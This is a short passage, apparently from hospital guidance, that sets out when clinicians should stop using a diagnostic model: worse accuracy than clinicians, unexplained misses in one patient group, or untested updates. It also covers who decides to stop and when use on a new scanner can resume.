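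The hospital should stop using the model altogether if corrected predictions become less accurate than its clinicians' own diagnoses, or if the model repeatedly misses disease in the same group of patients and nobody can explain why. It should also stop if an update takes effect before anyone has tested it. Clinicians need to know in advance who can make this decision and how to reach that person during a shift. The hospital can use the model on the new machine again once a repaired version has passed the same tests on that machine's scans.
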